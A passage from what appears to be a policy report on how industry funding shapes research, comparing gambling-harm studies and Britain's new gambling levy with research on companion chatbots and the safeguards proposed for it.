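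The sums were larger elsewhere. Livingstone (2023), in *The End of 'Responsible Gambling'*, cites an American centre that claims $40 million in resources for gambling research, much of it from casino companies and equipment makers. In Australia, the association of licensed clubs in New South Wales said in 2017 that its research partnership with the University of Sydney and Alex Blaszczynski had reached A$2.5 million, less than 0.1% of what the clubs' gambling machines took in 2022. Livingstone argues that this money helped make "responsible gambling" the standard way of thinking about harm and crowded out research on products. He also calls responsible gambling a smokescreen. The funding figures can't show that the industry intended it as one, and he openly urges researchers to take sides against the industry.

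Counts of research topics fit part of the critics' case. *A mapping review of research on gambling harm in three regulatory environments* sorted 1,424 publications from 2008 to 2017 by main subject. Psychological factors were the main subject of 32.7% of them, and types of gambling, a category that includes structural characteristics, of 7.5%. The share on psychological factors was 39.9% in Canada, 25.5% in Australia and 17.7% in New Zealand, where policy treats gambling as a public health matter.

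This pattern shows that what researchers study varies with their surroundings, but the review did not compare industry funding with other funding. New Zealand's share is based on only 62 publications. Canadian provinces run legal gambling, so a government grant there also involves a commercial interest. Baxter (2022) examined 1,189 research reports from Canada and three similar countries and found that governments rarely studied effective measures that might reduce their gambling revenue, unless a law required them to.

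The gambling industry has funded some research on product design. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reviewed 78 articles on design tools meant to curb excessive play, and 21 had direct industry funding. Another eight had money from government agencies that gambling revenue supports. Most of the studies were brief, and only 29% measured anything after the day the tool was introduced. This leaves room for bias from asking easy questions, but the review's figures do not show that industry-funded studies were shorter than the rest.

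The Australian gaming machine trial of 2001 is the best counterexample to the idea that industry funding decides the result. Gaming operators paid for it, and Blaszczynski and his colleagues still supported a $1 maximum bet. Operators would presumably have preferred no new limit, even if, as a sceptic could argue, this was the change that cost them least.

### Do funded studies reach different results?

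Researchers have tested for bias by comparing industry-funded gambling studies with others. The first comparison covered 29 studies of responsible gambling measures. It found no significant association between funding source and any of the features examined, such as whether a study had a comparison group, measured people repeatedly or used an established scale.

With so few studies and such a strict test, the analysis could have detected only a very large difference. Suppose industry had funded ten of the 29 studies. If only two of those ten had a comparison group, against 15 of the other 19, the gap would still not have counted as significant. The researchers warned that the sample might be too small. They also found that more than 30% of the studies did not disclose who funded them.

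Largely the same team later compared a much larger sample of 720 quantitative studies published between 2008 and 2018. Industry-funded studies were no more likely than others to confirm or reject their hypotheses. This counts against the suspicion that funded researchers routinely manipulate their data to get the answer they predicted.

But a confirmed hypothesis can be good or bad for the industry. One hypothesis may be that impulsive people gamble more, and another that faster machines cause larger losses. If both are confirmed, the comparison would show no difference between funders, even if the industry had paid for every study of impulsive people and none of the studies of machines. The comparison also left out qualitative research and unpublished studies.

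The three researchers who wrote the Reno Model took part in both comparisons, and five lottery operators and the New South Wales clubs paid for the second. The researchers disclosed this and said they did not consider it a conflict of interest. GREO advises caution about both comparisons, partly because of the funding and partly because they examined only a few possible kinds of bias. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the results because of the funding alone, since the comparisons tested whether funding predicts results. The narrow range of biases examined is a much stronger objection.

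In some respects, industry-funded research looks better than other research. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review of British treatment studies, cites evidence that industry-funded experiments more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed. Industry-funded studies were also more likely to include a declaration of conflicts of interest. Researchers may take more care when they expect their work to be distrusted.

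Poor disclosure weakens all of these comparisons. In the review of design tools, 38 of the 78 articles had no statement about conflicts of interest, and 20 gave too little information to identify a funder. Only two listed all the funding their authors had received in the previous five years. A researcher who built a career on industry grants and then won one government grant would therefore usually count as independent.

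Together, the comparisons make crude bias in methods or analysis less likely, but they barely address the critics' main complaint, about which questions get funded. Someone could test that complaint by sorting the same 720 studies by topic and by whether each result would favour restricting a product.

### Britain moves from donations to a levy

In 2013, Cassidy and colleagues recommended that a compulsory levy, administered by research councils, pay for gambling research. Britain introduced a compulsory levy in April 2025. Licensed operators pay a rate of up to 1.1%, and the government divides the money between treatment (50%), prevention (30%) and research (20%). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, is responsible for most of the research programme.

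Gambling harms research received £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. That is about 40 times what the Responsible Gambling Trust had planned to spend on research in 2013–14, without adjusting for inflation.

In June 2025 UKRI invited bids for a £10 million centre to coordinate research funded by the UK's new gambling levy. The call described partnerships with outside organisations as essential and included industry among them. Public health researchers objected in The BMJ's *Doomed to failure* (2025). According to Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have*, they warned that the safeguards against conflicts of interest were too weak and that the research would lead to more harm.

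UKRI replied that "industry" meant any kind of business and that nobody had to work with gambling companies. It had revised the call seven times by late August, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025). Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling advertising, told the magazine that the research themes could still have been written by the industry, which he said was comfortable with studies of individual weakness. The current themes include mental illness and other individual risk factors, but also product design, operators' practices and algorithms, so researchers on either side of the dispute could fit into the programme.

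Under the revised rules, operators who pay the levy cannot receive its research money, and UKRI does not expect researchers to hold grants from those operators at the same time. UKRI allows contact with the industry only for a limited purpose, such as getting proprietary data. The company may not fund the study or co-author it, and UKRI must approve the arrangement in advance.

Cassidy also wanted a five-year waiting period for anyone who had taken industry money. Other academics suggested at least three years. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, answered that this would exclude almost every established gambling researcher in Britain, because GambleAware had been the main source of grants. He acknowledged his own interest in the matter, but the problem is real. A ban would punish people for having used the main funding available, and would leave the new programme short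 of experience. Full disclosure of past grants, together with reviewers from outside the field, would address much of the same worry with less harm.

The critics have interests too. *The battle for the gambling levy millions* (2025), a hostile blog post, accuses public health academics of fighting over the new money and pressing UKRI to change its terms. The tone is unfair, but a researcher who depends on a programme about gambling harm has some reason to keep finding harm. Cassidy and colleagues themselves wrote that no source of funding is neutral.

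Heather Wardle, who led the Lancet Commission, now heads the new centre, which UKRI describes as the first in the UK to be free from industry involvement. It will coordinate 19 research partnerships at UK universities. UKRI has since offered another £18 million, in grants of up to £2 million each, with bids due on 8 December 2026 (UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants*). Wardle has already argued publicly for population-wide measures, so studies that could prove her wrong will be a good test of the centre's independence from its leader's views.

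Under the levy, operators no longer choose the projects, but they still control their data. Applicants for the centre had to supply letters of support from whoever controlled any data they had already arranged to use, and UKRI's rules don't oblige operators to write one. Cassidy and colleagues had also proposed making data access for researchers a condition of a gambling licence, which would have filled this gap.

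### Company ties in chatbot research

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of who funds research on companion chatbots. A researcher could make one fairly easily by recording the funders, authors' employers and data source for each of the 37 studies of AI dependence that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed. Until then, there is little evidence on whether company money has skewed the field.

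Individual researchers' ties to AI companies are easy to find. Four researchers on the four-week MIT trial worked at OpenAI, whose chatbot they were testing. The team still reported that people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent. The trial had no group without a chatbot, but that does not necessarily reflect OpenAI's influence. Kirk and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also gave every participant a chatbot at least once.

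OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress raise a more serious problem because outsiders cannot repeat any step of the work on the same records. The company defined the signs of distress, built the detector, chose the conversations to check and published the totals. The figures may be accurate, and publishing them was not obviously in OpenAI's interest, since they led to headlines about a million people in crisis. But when the company changes its method, as it has said it will, nobody else will be able to tell how much of any improvement is real.

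The company also pays for advice and outside research. In October 2025 it announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, mostly academics, and said it remained responsible for its decisions. One member works at the Digital Wellness Lab, which worked with Gallup on the survey of 16,000 young people. Readers of such work should know about the connection, though it is no reason to think the survey was slanted.

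In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. Britain's gambling levy provides more than ten times as much for research in a single year. A fund for mental health research may attract more studies of distressed users than of design features such as messages urging users to keep chatting. That would repeat the pattern critics describe in gambling research, though there is no evidence yet that this has happened in chatbot research.

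Some child-safety groups also work with the companies. OpenAI announced a partnership with Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in January 2024. In 2025 the group concluded that companion apps were unsafe for anyone under 18, and later that year it criticised how ChatGPT and other assistants responded to teenagers with mental health problems. Groups that partner with a company can therefore still criticise it, especially if they have other sources of income.

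A smaller organisation would be in a weaker position, because research that relies on a single company can lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its findings. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in late 2025, it promised to fund an independent non-profit called the AI Safety Lab, but a year later the company was bankrupt.

The Stanford workshop that Anthropic helped to organise recommended partnerships between companies and universities. These would suit companies that want credibility, but also academics who need data, so the recommendation could be sound despite Anthropic's involvement. The important details are who would choose the research questions and whether a company could block a paper.

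Government funding replaces the companies' influence with the government's. The AI Security Institute belongs to the department that also promotes Britain's AI industry. The British state's interest is less direct than that of Canadian provinces, which get part of their revenue from gambling, and Kirk and colleagues' findings on attachment were not favourable to chatbots. Still, a government that hopes for investment from AI companies may be slow to fund studies of measures that would leave them with fewer users. This comparison with gambling is an inference, not a finding from either field.

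### Do researchers need the companies?

Defenders of collaboration with companies say that only the companies have the conversations and the models. This is largely true for rare harms, which only very large trials or the companies' own records could measure. Outsiders also lose access when a company withdraws a model. Since OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, outside researchers cannot repeat the MIT trial on the same product.

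In gambling, too, some of the most useful evidence required an operator's help. The Norwegian trial of telephone calls to gamblers who had lost heavily was possible only because the state gambling company could identify them and agreed to randomise them.

Researchers have still learned a great deal without the companies' records. Kirk and colleagues altered an open model, De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps from the outside, and Zhang and colleagues asked users to share their chat histories. These methods work well for studying common effects on willing participants, but badly for studying crises, people who would never join a study, and features that a company tests privately and never announces.

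Companies have to provide some of the data, but that does not mean they should choose the researchers, approve the questions or read the results first. A company can supply records to a study it neither funds nor controls, as UKRI's rules allow gambling operators to do.

Privacy is a better argument for caution. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing names doesn't make a long conversation anonymous. Researchers could run their analysis on a secure system that holds the conversations and receive only totals. For some questions, such as whether a detector correctly identifies suicidal intent, qualified people would need to read sample conversations, and users should have a say in whether their own are included.

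### Safeguards compared

The table compares how far the four most often discussed safeguards would block the routes of influence described at the start of this section. The ratings are a judgement based on the gambling evidence, and no study has tested them on chatbot research.

| Safeguard | Choice of questions | Access to data | Control over publication | Dependence on future grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
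| Compulsory levy | Strong | None | Strong for the studies it funds | Moves it from companies to a public funder |
| Pre-registration | None | None | Makes missing results visible | None |
| Independent data access | Moderate | Strong | Strong if companies have no veto | Moderate |
| Disclosure rules | None | None | Reveals restrictions | Reveals ties |

If a chatbot company with $10 billion in annual revenue paid a 1% levy, and a fifth of that went to research as in Britain, researchers would have $20 million a year. The law would have to define who pays, which is harder than in gambling because people use the same assistant to write code and to cope with grief. A levy on all of the assistant's revenue would be simple to collect but would charge companies for uses unrelated to companionship.

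Pre-registration means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results. It limits researchers' freedom to try several analyses and report the most convenient one. It also leaves a public record of studies that are never published. In this field, however, a company may already have looked at the data before it registers anything. Registration would therefore be most useful for experiments, if the company had to file the plan before the first user received the new version.

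Independent data access helps chatbot research most, because so much of the important evidence is in company records. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial model. It lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but only those with more than 45 million users in the EU, so a similar rule would miss most companion apps. A chatbot law could set a lower threshold, or base it on the share of users who treat the product as a friend. It would also need to bar companies from vetoing papers, while giving them a few weeks to point out errors or private information.

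Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard and the easiest to adopt now. Journals could ask researchers to disclose their funding from the past five years, any paid advisory work, the source of their data, any right a company had to review the paper, and which decisions a company's employees made. UKRI's ban on shared authorship would have kept the four OpenAI employees off the MIT paper's author list, but if they had still helped to design the trial, readers would have known less about the company's role.
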